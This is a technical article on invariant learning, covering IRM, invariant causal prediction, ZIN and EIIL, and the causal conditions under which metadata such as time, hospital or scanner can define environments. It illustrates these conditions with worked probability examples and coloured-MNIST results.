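# When a metadata variable can serve as an environment label for invariant learning

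## What an environment label does and why one is needed

Supervised learning fits a model that predicts one quantity, the label (Y), from other measured quantities, the features (X). The usual method, empirical risk minimization (ERM), picks the model with the lowest average error on the training data. This works when new data come from the same distribution as the training data. It can fail badly when they don't, because ERM uses any feature that lowers the average training error, regardless of why it helps. A feature has a spurious association with the label when it predicts the label in training but its relation to the label can change elsewhere. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard example. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can reach a low training error by classifying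 the landscape, but it will then misclassify a cow on a beach.

Invariant learning is a family of methods for finding and dropping such features. They rely on spurious associations usually varying in strength across data sources. Suppose pasture appears in 80% of the cow pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. The link between background and label differs between the two collections, while the link between the animal's shape and the label presumably does not. Each collection is an environment, meaning a group of examples drawn from one data distribution. By comparing environments, a method can keep the features whose relation to the label stays the same (the invariant features, X_v) and discard those whose relation changes (the spurious features, X_s).

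Researchers ordinarily shuffle their data, which prevents this comparison. The makers of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, took samples produced by different writers under different conditions and shuffled them so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that shuffling makes the two sets more alike but discards the information about what is stable from writer to writer.

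Invariant learning needs an input that ERM does not: an environment label, which is a variable that assigns each example to an environment. In a designed experiment, the design supplies this label. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) describes environments as natural experiments, with a base environment as the control group and the others as treatment groups. Most datasets have no ready-made environment label, but they often contain metadata (Z), such as a time stamp, a hospital or a scanner's serial number. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) notes that such side information may be abundant, but that it is unclear how best to turn it into environments. Whether Z can serve as an environment label depends on its causal relations to the other variables: it must not alter the process that produces the target label, be an effect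 of the target label or share a hidden cause with it, and it must change the spurious association.

### Causal graphs and d-separation

Those requirements are causal, and the standard language for them is the structural causal model. In such a model, as Camps-Valls, Gerhardus and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data*, define it, a function computes each variable from that variable's causal parents and a noise term, and the noise terms are independent of one another. The causal graph has an arrow from every parent to its child. An intervention replaces the function for one variable and leaves the other functions as they were. The smallest graph that shows what an environment label does has four variables:

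X_v → Y → X_s ← Z

For example, Y could be a diagnosis, X_v the exposures that cause the disease, X_s a drug in the patient's record, and Z the hospital. The disease leads to the prescription, and hospitals differ in how readily they prescribe. The arrow from Z to X_s means that Z changes how Y produces X_s. We assume for now that the hospital is unrelated to who falls ill.

The d-separation rule identifies which variables in a graph are independent once the values of certain others are known. A path is any sequence of arrows that joins two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Conditioning on the middle variable of a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C) blocks the path. A collider, where two arrows meet (A → B ← C), blocks the path unless we condition on it or one of its descendants. If a set of variables blocks every path between A and C, the set d-separates them, and A and C are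 independent given that set.

The only path between Y and Z is Y → X_s ← Z, and X_s is a collider on it, so by the rule the diagnosis is independent of the hospital given X_v. Patients with the same exposures have the same risk everywhere. Conditioning on X_s opens the path. For example, a doctor who knows that a patient received the drug can infer much less about the diagnosis if the hospital gives that drug to nearly everybody. So P(Y given X_v) is the same for all values of Z, while P(Y given X_s) and P(Y given X_v and X_s) vary with Z, barring an exact numerical coincidence. Every method that uses an environment label exploits this difference.

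The direct causes of Y are not the only set of variables with a stable relation to it. In the small graph, the empty set also has one, because Y and Z are independent when nothing is conditioned on, so the share of sick patients is the same in every hospital. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) states that Y's direct causes form an invariant set if the function and noise distribution that produce Y are the same in every environment and the noise is independent of those causes. Under the same conditions, any larger set that adds only variables Y does not affect is also invariant. A method therefore has to choose among several invariant sets, and the two main approaches choose differently.

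### Testing every set of features

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turned the idea into a two-step statistical procedure called invariant causal prediction.

1. For every subset of the features, the empty one included, test the hypothesis that Y relates to that subset in the same way in all environments. In the linear version this means that a single set of coefficients and a single error distribution fit every environment, with errors independent of the chosen features.
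2. Return the intersection of all the subsets that the test did not reject.

One simple version of the test fits a regression of Y on the subset to the pooled data, then checks whether the residuals have the same mean and variance in each environment as in the others. For example, in yeast experiments where biologists knocked out genes, the activity of one gene varied more under the interventions than without them, so the empty set failed the test. Given the activity of a second gene, the difference was no longer significant, so the set containing that gene passed.

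If the set of direct causes is invariant, intersecting ensures that, with probability at least 1 − α, the output contains only direct causes. A test at level α rejects the set of direct causes with probability at most α. Whenever the test does not reject it, it is one of the sets being intersected, so the intersection lies inside it. This guarantee holds however much or little the environments differ.

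The procedure is cautious and may return no features at all. This happens whenever the empty set passes, because the intersection is then empty. The empty set always passes with a single environment. It also passes in the hospital graph, where Z affects only the prescription and Y has the same distribution everywhere. An informative answer requires environments that shift the causes of Y as well. The procedure also becomes slow as features are added, since p features have 2^p subsets, and it needs features that are meaningful variables, unlike individual pixels.

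### Penalising features whose best predictor moves

Arjovsky and colleagues' invariant risk minimization (IRM) replaces the search over subsets with a training objective. The model consists of a representation Φ, which turns the raw input into features, and a classifier w, which turns those features into a prediction. The aim is to find a Φ for which the same w is optimal in every environment. For the usual loss functions, this means that the expected label, given the value of Φ, must be the same in every environment.

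A small linear system shows what the requirement rules out. Let X1 be Gaussian with variance σ², let Y equal X1 plus noise of variance σ², and let X2 equal Y plus noise of variance 1. Let σ² be 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. A regression of Y on both features puts a weight of 0.91 on X2 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second, so no single predictor is best in both. A regression on X1 alone gives a coefficient of exactly 1 in each. Only X1, which causes Y, supports a common predictor. The variance of the noise in Y also differs between the environments, so the residual test of invariant causal prediction would reject X1. IRM accepts X1 because it requires only that the average of Y given X1 be the same in both environments.

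Stated as a constraint, "w must be optimal in every environment" puts an optimisation problem inside another one. The practical version, IRMv1, uses a penalty instead:

minimise over Φ: Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · ‖ slope of R_e(w · Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1 ‖² ]

R_e is the average loss in environment e, Φ now outputs the prediction directly, and w is a dummy factor that rescales it. If the slope of the loss with respect to w is not zero at w = 1, rescaling the prediction would lower the loss in that environment, which is a sign that the predictor does not suit all environments equally. The weight λ sets how much predictive accuracy to give up for stability.

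IRM takes the environments as given. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, built a method for the case where the analyst has only a metadata variable Z and has to construct the environments from it. A function ρ takes Z as its input and returns K weights that add up to one, a soft assignment of the example to K environments. Write R(ω, Φ) for the average loss over all data with a shared classifier ω, and R_k for the same average with each example weighted by its share in environment k. Each environment also gets a classifier of its own, ω_k. For a fixed ρ the objective is

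R(ω, Φ) + λ · Σ_k [ R_k(ω, Φ) − R_k(ω_k, Φ) ]

with ω and Φ chosen to make it small and each ω_k chosen to fit its environment as well as possible. The bracket is the amount by which a specialist classifier beats the shared one. With stable features the specialist gains nothing. With a spurious feature it gains something, and the model pays λ times the gain.

The remaining step is to learn the partition. A useful partition is one across which spurious features look as unstable as possible, so ZIN chooses ρ to maximise the penalty while ω and Φ minimise the whole:

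minimise over ω and Φ, maximise over ρ and ω_1, …, ω_K: R(ω, Φ) + λ · Σ_k [ R_k(ω, Φ) − R_k(ω_k, Φ) ]

If Z is a time stamp and the spurious association weakened halfway through data collection, splitting the data near the midpoint gives the largest penalty, and ρ should settle there without anyone supplying the date. In their experiments, Lin and colleagues simplified the problem by replacing the bracket with a squared gradient, as IRMv1 does, and by training in two stages. They first fit an ordinary model while adjusting ρ to find the partition that gave it the largest penalty, then froze ρ and trained the final model against the penalty. They set K to 2 by default.

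With cross-entropy loss and a partition that puts each example in exactly one environment, the objective has a neat reading. For a given set of features its best achievable value is

H(Y given features) + λ · [ H(Y given features) − H(Y given features and ρ(Z)) ]

where H is conditional entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the label. The bracket measures how much the environment still reveals about the label to someone who already knows the features. It is zero exactly when Y is independent of ρ(Z) given those features, which is the independence that the graph promised for X_v and denied for X_s.

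These methods are still not reliable in every case. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives a simple setting in which IRM selects an invariant predictor that generalises worse than another invariant predictor. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) constructed problems in which the environments determine the invariant features, and an exhaustive search can find those features from a moderate number of samples. However, any fast algorithm that found them would also solve a problem presumed to be hard. The result depends on that assumption, which they do not derive from established hardness results, but it is a reason to doubt that good environment labels will always be enough in practice.

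### Why pooled data do not determine the invariant feature

In general, an algorithm cannot find the stable features in pooled data without an environment label. Lin and colleagues showed this with an example that has three binary variables, X1, X2 and Y, and two environments of equal size.

In process A, X1 is the invariant feature. It is a fair coin flip, and Y copies it with probability 0.75 in both environments. X2 then copies Y, with probability 0.8 in environment 1 and 0.9 in environment 2.

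In process B, X1 and X2 swap roles. X2 is a fair coin flip, and Y copies it with probability 0.85 in both environments. X1 copies Y with probability 0.8 in environment 1 and 0.7 in environment 2.

Pool the two environments of process A, and X2 agrees with Y in 85% of cases, the average of 80% and 90%. Given Y, whether X1 agrees with it is independent of whether X2 does, so the joint probabilities are simple products:

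- both features agree with Y: 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375
- only X1 agrees: 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125
- only X2 agrees: 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.2125
- neither agrees: 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375

In process B, X2 agrees with Y in 85% of cases by construction, and X1 agrees with Y in 75%, the average of 80% and 70%. The four products are therefore the same as in process A. Y is 0 or 1 with equal probability in both processes, so the pooled distributions are identical. Any algorithm that receives only the pooled data, however much of it there is, must give the same answer for A and B, and that answer is wrong for at least one of them.

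The environment label brings the difference back.

| How often the feature agrees with Y | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process A, X1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Process A, X2 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Process B, X1 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Process B, X2 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The two processes have the same last column but differ in the two columns before it. In each process, the invariant feature is the one with equal entries.

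The two approaches use this table differently. Invariant causal prediction, applied to process A with plenty of data, accepts {X1} and rejects {X2} and {X1, X2}. But it also accepts the empty set, because Y equals 1 in half the cases in both environments, so it returns nothing. Suppose the distribution of the cause, X1, had also differed between environments, with X1 equal to 1 in 50% of cases in environment 1 and 80% in environment 2. Then Y would equal 1 in 50% and 65% of cases respectively, and the procedure would reject the empty set and return X1.

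The penalty approach does not have this problem, because an empty feature set predicts badly and the loss term rules it out. The difficulty is choosing λ. With the true environments as the partition, the invariant feature X1 alone leaves 0.811 bits of uncertainty about Y in process A and incurs no penalty. Using both features leaves only 0.511 bits but adds a penalty of 0.0123λ bits. X1 alone therefore gives the lowest total only when λ is above about 24 (about 17 in process B). The penalty per unit of λ is small because a rate of 0.8 is close to 0.9, so an analyst who sets λ to 5 keeps both features even with perfect environment labels.

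The example is not a freak. Lin and colleagues proved that for practically any pooled distribution one can write down a rival process with different invariant features, at least one of them spurious in the original, that produces exactly the same distribution. The construction swaps the roles. Draw the old spurious features X_s first and treat them as the causes. Then generate Y from them by putting a uniform random number through the inverse of the cumulative distribution of Y given X_s, which yields a Y with just the right distribution. Finally generate the old X_v in the same way from its distribution given Y and X_s. The three steps multiply to

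P(X_s) · P(Y given X_s) · P(X_v given Y and X_s) = P(X_v, X_s, Y)

which is the distribution one started with. When X_v has several components, it is enough to swap one of them. At bottom this is the chain rule of probability: a joint distribution factorises in any order, and nothing in it marks one order as the causal one.

The theorem lets the functions and the noise take any form, and restricting them can sometimes make it possible to recover causal direction from a single distribution. Peters and colleagues list several sources of information about causal direction, including non-Gaussian noise, nonlinear relations and patterns of conditional independence. Conditional independence does not help in the binary example, because X1 and X2 are independent given Y under both processes. The other restrictions are substantive assumptions about how the data arose, and they are hard to defend for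 images or free text. The remaining options are to assume something about which features are likely to be spurious, or to use a variable other than the features and the label.

The example also shows that the choice of environment variable determines which feature appears stable. One way of splitting the pooled sample into two halves makes X1 stable and X2 unstable, and another does the reverse.

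### The digit-and-colour test

Neural networks have the same problem on images built to match the two processes. Arjovsky and colleagues had already built the first version, coloured MNIST. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and the digits 5 to 9 the other, and flipped 25% of the labels at random. They then coloured each image red or green so that the colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test environment. Shape is the invariant feature and colour is the spurious one, with the same numbers as process A. ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test. IRM, which used the environment labels, reached 70.8% and 66.9%. Because of the flipped labels, no predictor that ignores colour can exceed 75% on average.

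Lin and colleagues added a mirror image built on process B. There the label follows the colour 85% of the time everywhere, and the shape of the digit is the feature whose relation to the label changes, down to 10% agreement in the test. They ran five methods on both datasets and reported these test accuracies in 2022:

| Method | True environments supplied | Shape invariant | Colour invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
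| ERM on the invariant feature only | no | 72.1% | 85.0% |
| ERM | no | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from failure | no | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | no | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

ERM relies mostly on colour in both cases, because colour is the better predictor in the pooled data. This does severe harm when colour is spurious and little harm otherwise. Learning from failure, which gives extra weight to examples that a simple model gets wrong, shows a similar pattern.

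EIIL, the method of Creager and colleagues, infers the environments instead of requiring them as input. It first trains a reference model with ERM, then searches for the division of the training data under which that model most strongly violates invariance, and finally runs an invariant learner such as IRM on the resulting groups. If the reference model uses colour, the worst division separates the images whose colour agrees with the label from those whose colour disagrees. The relationship between colour and label then differs sharply between the two groups, so the invariant learner drops colour. This is correct on coloured MNIST, where EIIL slightly outscored IRM with the true environments. On the mirror-image dataset, the reference model also uses colour and EIIL again drops it, even though colour is the feature to keep. EIIL's training accuracy of 74.0% on that dataset is about what shape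 alone would give, which fits this explanation.

EIIL thus assumes that whatever an ordinary model learns first is spurious. Creager and colleagues acknowledged this and tested it by varying the share of flipped labels in coloured MNIST, which changes whether shape or colour predicts better in training. With more than 20% of labels flipped, the reference model learned colour, and EIIL matched or beat IRM. Between 10% and 20%, EIIL did worse than IRM but better than ERM. Below 10%, the reference model learned shape, ERM did well and EIIL failed. When they replaced the trained reference model with one hand-coded to use only colour, EIIL did well at every noise level, but building such a model requires knowing in advance which feature is spurious.

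IRM with true environments is the only method in the table, apart from ERM restricted to the right feature, that comes close to the best achievable accuracy on both datasets. However, the experimenters generated the environments themselves, so they knew that the environments differed only in the strength of the spurious association, which is seldom known when environments come from metadata.

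## The label mechanism must be the same for every value of the variable

The coloured digits followed the same labelling rule in both environments, but this is not guaranteed when a time stamp or a hospital defines the environments. If Z changes how the causes produce the label Y, the relationship between Y and its direct causes varies across environments, and a method that drops every feature whose relationship to Y varies will drop those causes. The fixed-mechanism condition excludes this case by requiring that Y be independent of Z given X_v.

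### Three forms of the condition

Peters and colleagues write the condition as Y = g(X_v, ε), where the function g and the distribution of the noise ε are the same in every environment, and ε is independent of X_v in each. They prove that this is equivalent to Y having the same distribution given X_v = x in any two environments where the value x occurs. The equation directly implies these equal distributions. For the converse, one builds g from the distribution of Y given X_v, with the same device that Lin and colleagues used to swap the roles of the features. Since that distribution does not depend on the environment, neither does g.

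The condition can be written as an independence statement, Y ⊥ Z given X_v, which is easy to read off a causal graph. Taken literally, this statement treats Z as a random variable, but a hospital or a calendar year is often an index that someone chose. *Transitional Conditional Independence* (Forré, 2021) defines a version of independence that covers such indices. Under that definition, the statement holds when a single rule for turning X_v into a distribution over Y works in every environment, and the environments don't need probabilities. This agrees with the ordinary definition when there are finitely many environments and all of them occur in the data, so the difference matters mainly when Z is continuous, as time is.

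Lin and colleagues use conditional entropy. Condition 1 of ZIN is

H(Y given X_v and ρ(Z)) = H(Y given X_v) for every function ρ.

In terms of the ZIN objective, X_v incurs no penalty, however the analyst computes environments from Z.

X_v need not contain every cause of the label. For example, a dataset may record age and weight but not salt intake, which also affects blood pressure. *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables* (2026) covers models in which unrecorded causes simply add to the effect of the recorded ones. The unrecorded causes then become part of the noise, and the mechanism stays fixed as long as the environments do not act on them. But if a public campaign cuts salt intake in one year, the distribution of blood pressure at a given age and weight changes, even though the body works as before. A path from Z to Y through an unrecorded variable therefore breaks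 invariance just as a direct arrow would.

### Every partition inherits the condition

ZIN searches over many partitions, and an analyst could hardly check the condition for each of them. Fortunately it is enough to check Z itself. Suppose H(Y given X_v and Z) = H(Y given X_v). Lin and colleagues prove Condition 1 from this with two inequalities:

1. ρ(Z) is a function of Z and so contains no information that Z lacks. Hence H(Y given X_v and ρ(Z)) ≥ H(Y given X_v and Z) = H(Y given X_v).
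2. Extra information never increases entropy. Hence H(Y given X_v and ρ(Z)) ≤ H(Y given X_v).

So the two sides must be equal. The argument applies to splitting years into decades, grouping hospitals by region, and any grouping that a neural network learns from Z.

The label mechanism can look the same across the groups of a single partition even when it differs between values of the variable, because a coarse grouping can average the difference away. Suppose two coding teams with different habits work in alternate years, and the features have the same distribution every year. If a twelve-year record is split in the middle, each half contains three years from each team, so the label mechanism looks the same in both. Splitting the record into odd and even years exposes the difference. Invariant causal prediction run on the two halves requires the mechanism to be the same only across that split,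 but ZIN requires it to be the same across every split, because it searches for the partition with the largest penalty. With a flexible enough ρ, ZIN would tend to select the split into odd and even years.

### Equal averages are enough for some methods

IRM with squared error requires less than the full condition because, as the Gaussian example showed, it compares only the mean of Y given X_v across environments. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* states that equal conditional means are strictly weaker than independence of Y and Z given the features. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) builds the weaker requirement into its causal model, where environments may change the distribution of the label but must preserve its mean given the causal features. ZIN's condition also weakens for regression, where Lin and colleagues replace entropy with the lowest achievable squared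 error, because knowing the environment lowers that error only if the mean of Y given the features differs between environments.

Suppose a laboratory replaces its measuring device with a noisier one that is still correct on average. Time then meets the weaker condition but does not meet the full one, so it can still be used as an environment label for IRM with squared error, while invariant causal prediction would reject the true causes.

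The two requirements are equivalent for binary labels, because the mean of a 0–1 label is the probability that it equals 1, which determines its whole distribution. Turning a noisy measurement into a yes-or-no label can therefore create a violation. Suppose a patient's true value is one unit above the diagnostic threshold. With Gaussian measurement noise, the patient gets a positive label with probability 0.84 if the noise has standard deviation 1, and 0.69 if it has standard deviation 2.

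### Environments must overlap in their features

Conditional distributions can be compared across environments only at values that occur in more than one of them. If a clinic saw patients under 50 before 2010 and patients over 60 afterwards, no age occurs in both periods, so the data cannot show whether the risk at a given age changed. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* makes the general point that an environment's conditional distribution is unconstrained where it has no examples, so invariance is meaningful only on the range that the environments share. Outside that range, an analyst has to extrapolate with a model such as a straight line, and the conclusion about invariance then depends partly on whether that model is correct.

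Poor overlap can also make statistical tests indicate a difference in the label mechanism when only the features differ. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* reports simulations with five environments, samples of 2,000 and a nominal error rate of 5%. Each test was applied to the true direct causes, so every rejection was an error. With a linear mechanism, a test that grouped examples by the prediction of a pooled regression rejected the true causes in 49% of runs. The generalised covariance measure, a standard test of conditional independence, rejected them in every run. It requires an estimate of how likely each environment is given the features, and after large shifts the features nearly determine the environment. The best design grouped examples by their features and shuffled environment labels within each group. Its error rate was between 6% and 9% across three mechanisms. However,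 when an effect of the label was wrongly included among the causes, it detected the mistake in only 28% of runs, compared with 81% for the test based on pooled predictions.

Invariant learning needs large differences between environments, but those differences shrink the region in which anyone can verify that the label mechanism is the same in all of them.

### When the labelling rule changes

The clearest violation is a direct effect of Z on Y, such as when someone revises the labelling rule in a given year. In a hypothetical disease registry, half the patients have an exposure, X1, that causes the disease. Under the old definition, 80% of exposed and 20% of unexposed patients receive the diagnosis, Y. In 2015 the registry broadens the definition, and the shares rise to 90% and 40%. Whether doctors prescribe a certain drug, X2, matches the diagnosis in 80% of cases before 2015 and 90% afterwards,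 the same rates as for the spurious feature in process A. Half the records come from each period.

With the two periods as environments, the ZIN objective takes these values, in bits:

| Features kept | Uncertainty left | Penalty per unit of λ | Total at λ = 50 | Total at λ = 50 under one rule throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.984 | 0.0167 | 1.82 | 1.00 |
| X1 (the cause) | 0.746 | 0.0246 | 1.98 | 0.72 |
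| X2 (spurious) | 0.604 | 0.0202 | 1.61 | 1.33 |
| Both | 0.474 | 0.0251 | 1.73 | 1.02 |

If the old rule had stayed in force, the method would have selected X1 alone for any λ above about 23. After the revision, it never selects X1 alone. It keeps both features when λ is below about 26, only the drug when λ is between about 26 and 109, and neither above that. Raising λ is the natural response to a suspected spurious feature, but here it removes X1, the cause, before it removes the drug.

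Lin and colleagues prove a general result of this kind in Proposition 1 of ZIN. If some partition reveals more about the label than X_v does, another set of features achieves a lower value of the objective than X_v when λ is large enough. Their proof compares X_v with the largest set of features that incurs no penalty under any partition. The penalty on X_v grows with λ while the other set's loss stays bounded, so X_v eventually has the higher objective value. The proof assumes that a penalty-free set exists. The registry has none, since even the empty set incurs a penalty from the rise in diagnoses from 50% to 65%. In such cases the outcome for large λ depends on which set has the smallest penalty, and there is no reason to expect that set to be the causes.

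### How invariant causal prediction fails

On the same registry data, invariant causal prediction would be safer, because with enough records it rejects all four feature sets and returns nothing. Peters and colleagues explain that this usually happens when Z directly affects the label Y. An arrow from Z to Y has no variable in the middle to condition on, so no set of features can make the two independent. Their argument assumes faithfulness, meaning that no effects cancel exactly.

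An empty answer is ambiguous, because the procedure returns nothing both when no set passes and when the empty set passes. Checking whether any set passed distinguishes these cases. Peters and colleagues made this check on the yeast data, discarding a target gene unless at least one set of predictors fitted with a p-value above 0.1. Six of the eight gene pairs they could then check were correct. When they lowered the cutoff to 0.01, the procedure produced 21 pairs, of which nine were correct. They also enforced the fixed-mechanism condition by leaving out the strains in which biologists had deleted the target gene.

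A change in the label mechanism is not always detectable. Suppose X1 is a fair coin flip that causes Y, and a revised rule lowers their agreement from 80% to 70% without changing the overall share of positive labels. Suppose also that X2 copies Y with probability 0.85 throughout. Process B, in which X2 was the cause and the label mechanism was fixed, had the same agreement rates. The two processes give the same joint distribution of X1, X2 and Y in each environment, so no test on these data can tell them apart, even with the environment labels. Invariant causal prediction accepts the empty set and {X2}, so it returns no variables. ZIN, with a large enough λ, keeps only X2, which is right in process B but wrong here. This case relies on an exact cancellation, but a near-cancellation would be just as hard to detect in a modest sample.

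Invariant causal prediction can also return a wrong set. Peters and colleagues give an example in which X2 is the direct cause but the procedure returns X1. One graph that produces this result is Z → X1 → X2 → Y with a hidden common cause of X2 and Y. Conditioning on X2 alone opens a path from Z through the hidden variable, so {X2} fails. Both {X1} and {X1, X2} pass, and their intersection is {X1}. The error is limited, because X1 still affects Y indirectly. Peters and colleagues prove that under faithfulness the output contains only ancestors of Y (its direct or indirect causes), because any accepted set still passes after its non-ancestors are removed one at a time.

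The guarantee against false causes depends on the true set passing the test, and the intersection need not be invariant. Forré points out that in the chain Z → X2 → X1 → Y, both {X1} and {X2} are invariant but their intersection, the empty set, is not. Sampling error can also break the guarantee, by making the test reject the true set. In simulations with 1,000 samples, *What Environment Invariance Identifies* found an average of 0.38 false causes per run because the test sometimes rejected the true set, even though the label mechanism was fixed by construction.

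### Adding the variable to the predictors

If Z affects the label, one remedy is to count it among the causes. Peters and colleagues allow an analyst to split the data by any function of a variable that the label does not affect, even one of the predictors. They rely on the local Markov property, which states that a variable is independent of everything it does not affect, given its direct causes. If Z is a direct cause of the label, it belongs to the conditioning set, and an environment computed from Z adds no information beyond Z itself.

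Lin and colleagues instead do not allow any parent of the label to be Z. The two positions are consistent because ZIN keeps Z out of the features. If Z is a parent of the label, X_v lacks that direct cause, so Z adds information about the label and Condition 1 fails.

Moving Z into the features would not rescue ZIN. For any other features W,

H(Y given W and Z) − H(Y given W, Z and ρ(Z)) = 0

because anyone who knows Z also knows ρ(Z). Every set that contains Z escapes the penalty, whatever spurious features come with it, and the method turns into ERM. Lin and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that adding a feature never cancels the penalty on a spurious one.

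Invariant causal prediction loses power in a similar way. If the environments are the periods before and after 2015 and the year is a predictor, no year occurs in both environments. A fully general test then cannot compare the same year across environments and must accept the set {year}, so the intersection of the accepted sets can contain at most the year. Peters and colleagues expect more power when the splitting variable is not among the predictors. A linear test can regain some power by extrapolating from one period to the other, provided the relation is linear.

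A better compromise is to condition only on the part of Z that changes the label. In the registry, that part is an indicator for which definition was in force. Given X1 and the indicator, the diagnosis is independent of the year, so years under the same definition are valid environments. The analyst can compare 2010 with 2014, or 2016 with 2020, but not 2014 with 2016. The analyst must know when the definition changed, and the approach helps only if the spurious association varied between years under the same definition.

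### Correcting the label or discarding environments

Another fix is to remove the effect of Z from the label before training. Lin and colleagues did this when they predicted house prices with the year of construction as Z. The year may well affect the price directly, so they normalised prices within each construction year and predicted the normalised price.

Normalising can introduce a new violation. Suppose the price, in thousands, equals the floor area in square metres plus a year effect and some noise. Let the average area be 100 for houses built in 1910 and 150 for those built in 1940. Subtracting each year's mean price removes the year effect, but it also removes the average area. A house of 150 square metres then has a normalised price of 50 if built in 1910 and 0 if built in 1940, so the normalised price depends on the year even at a fixed area. Measuring area relative to the year's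 average solves this, as does estimating the year effects and the coefficient of area in one regression. Neither fix helps if the price of an extra square metre differs between years. A yes-or-no label has no mean to subtract from each case, so the clean solution is to apply one definition to the original test results, if they are still available.

When the mechanism changes in only a few environments, an analyst may be able to tolerate the change without modelling it. Peters and colleagues propose assuming that the mechanism differs in at most V environments, without specifying which ones. A set of features passes if its relation to the label is the same across some group containing all but V of the environments. With ten hospitals and V = 2, the analyst can test each of the 45 groups of eight and reject a set only if every group rejects it. The true causes are still protected against false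 rejection, because at least one group contains only hospitals with the ordinary mechanism. But a spurious set also needs to pass in only one of the 45 groups, so the procedure accepts more sets and identifies fewer causes.

The choice of V has to come from outside knowledge, such as a belief that coding errors affected one or two sites. This repair suits isolated faults better than lasting reforms. If a rule changes halfway through a ten-year record, the mechanism differs in five of the ten years. Allowing for that requires V = 5, which would also accept any feature whose relation to the label held steady in only five of those years. With only two environments the repair is useless, because setting one aside leaves nothing to compare.

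## The variable must not be an effect of the label

The fixed-mechanism condition can also fail because the label affects Z, even if Z has no effect on the label. The process that produces the label is then the same everywhere, but grouping examples by an effect of their labels partly groups them by the labels themselves, so the relation between X_v and Y differs between the groups. Camps-Valls and colleagues exclude such variables in their definition of an environment variable, which may cause the features but may not be a direct or indirect effect of Y.

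### Splitting on a variable that the label does not affect

Invariant causal prediction returns no causes when all the data come from one environment. Peters and colleagues allow an analyst to split such data into environments using any function h(U) of a variable U that is not a descendant of the label Y. For example, U could be a date and h(U) its decade. The probability that the procedure returns a false cause is still at most α.

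They derive this from the local Markov property, which follows from the structural causal model in three steps:

1. Write Y = g(X_v, ε). Tracing the arrows back from U leads only to the noise terms of U and its ancestors. Y is not among those ancestors, so ε plays no part in determining U. It plays no part in determining X_v either, because Y does not affect its own causes.
2. The noise terms are independent of one another, so ε is independent of X_v and U taken together.
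3. Among examples with X_v = x and h(U) = z, Y therefore equals g(x, ε) with ε distributed as usual. So P(Y given X_v = x and h(U) = z) = P(Y given X_v = x).

If U is a descendant of Y, step 1 fails because the noise ε helps determine U, so selecting examples by U also selects them by ε. Step 2 fails if U and Y share a hidden cause.

The function h can also come from an algorithm, such as clustering. According to *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018), the error guarantee covers environments estimated this way as long as the estimate uses no descendants of Y.

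The rule protects against false causes but does not guarantee that the procedure will find any true ones, and Peters and colleagues left open which causes such a split can identify. A coin tossed for each patient satisfies the rule because it is not a descendant of the diagnosis. However, the two groups it creates have the same distribution, so the empty set passes the invariance test and the procedure returns no causes. A variable that shifts the data only slightly is little better in a modest sample. For one class of shifts, Zhou and colleagues derive a threshold sample size proportional to 1/γ², where γ measures how far apart the environments are, so halving γ quadruples the number of examples needed.

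### A device chosen after a provisional diagnosis

Suppose half of all patients have an exposure (X_v = 1), and disease status Y equals X_v with probability 0.75. Doctors form a provisional diagnosis from the symptoms and send suspected cases to a high-resolution scanner (Z = 1) and everyone else to a standard one (Z = 0). The provisional diagnosis is right for 90% of patients, whatever their exposure, so Z equals Y with probability 0.9.

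Of 1,000 exposed patients, 750 are sick. 675 of the sick patients and 25 of the healthy ones are scanned on the high-resolution scanner, so P(Y = 1 given X_v = 1) is 675/700, or 0.964, on that scanner. The other 75 sick and 225 healthy patients are scanned on the standard scanner, where the probability is 75/300, or 0.25. For unexposed patients, the probabilities of disease are 0.75 on the high-resolution scanner and 0.036 on the standard one. The exposure has the same effect on everybody, but its relation to the disease appears highly unstable when the scanners are treated as environments.

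To see what an invariant learner would do, add a drug, X_s, whose presence in the record matches the disease in 90% of cases on the high-resolution scanner and 80% on the standard one. Process A had the same two rates, but with valid environments. The ZIN objective has these components, in bits:

| Features kept | Uncertainty left | Penalty per unit of λ, scanner as environment | Penalty per unit of λ, process A |
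|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.531 | 0 |
| X_v (the cause) | 0.811 | 0.412 | 0 |
| X_s (spurious) | 0.605 | 0.294 | 0.014 |
| Both | 0.508 | 0.246 | 0.012 |

Keeping both features gives the lowest uncertainty and the lowest penalty, so the method keeps both at every λ, as ERM would. The penalty measures how much information the environment adds about the label once the features are known. When the environment is nearly a copy of the label, it adds less information the better the features already predict the label, so the penalty is lower for more predictive features, whether or not they are stable.

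Invariant causal prediction does less harm here. With enough data it rejects all four sets and returns nothing.

### Indirect effects of the label

The rule also excludes variables that the label affects only through other variables, and these can do more damage. Suppose the drug matches the disease in 85% of cases, and Z is now the follow-up clinic, which depends on the drug:

X_v → Y → X_s → Z

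Suppose the clinic Z equals drug use X_s with probability 0.9. Then 91% of exposed patients have the disease at one clinic and 46% at the other. Among patients who take the drug, 85% have the disease at both clinics, because the clinic gives no further information about the disease once we know whether a patient takes the drug.

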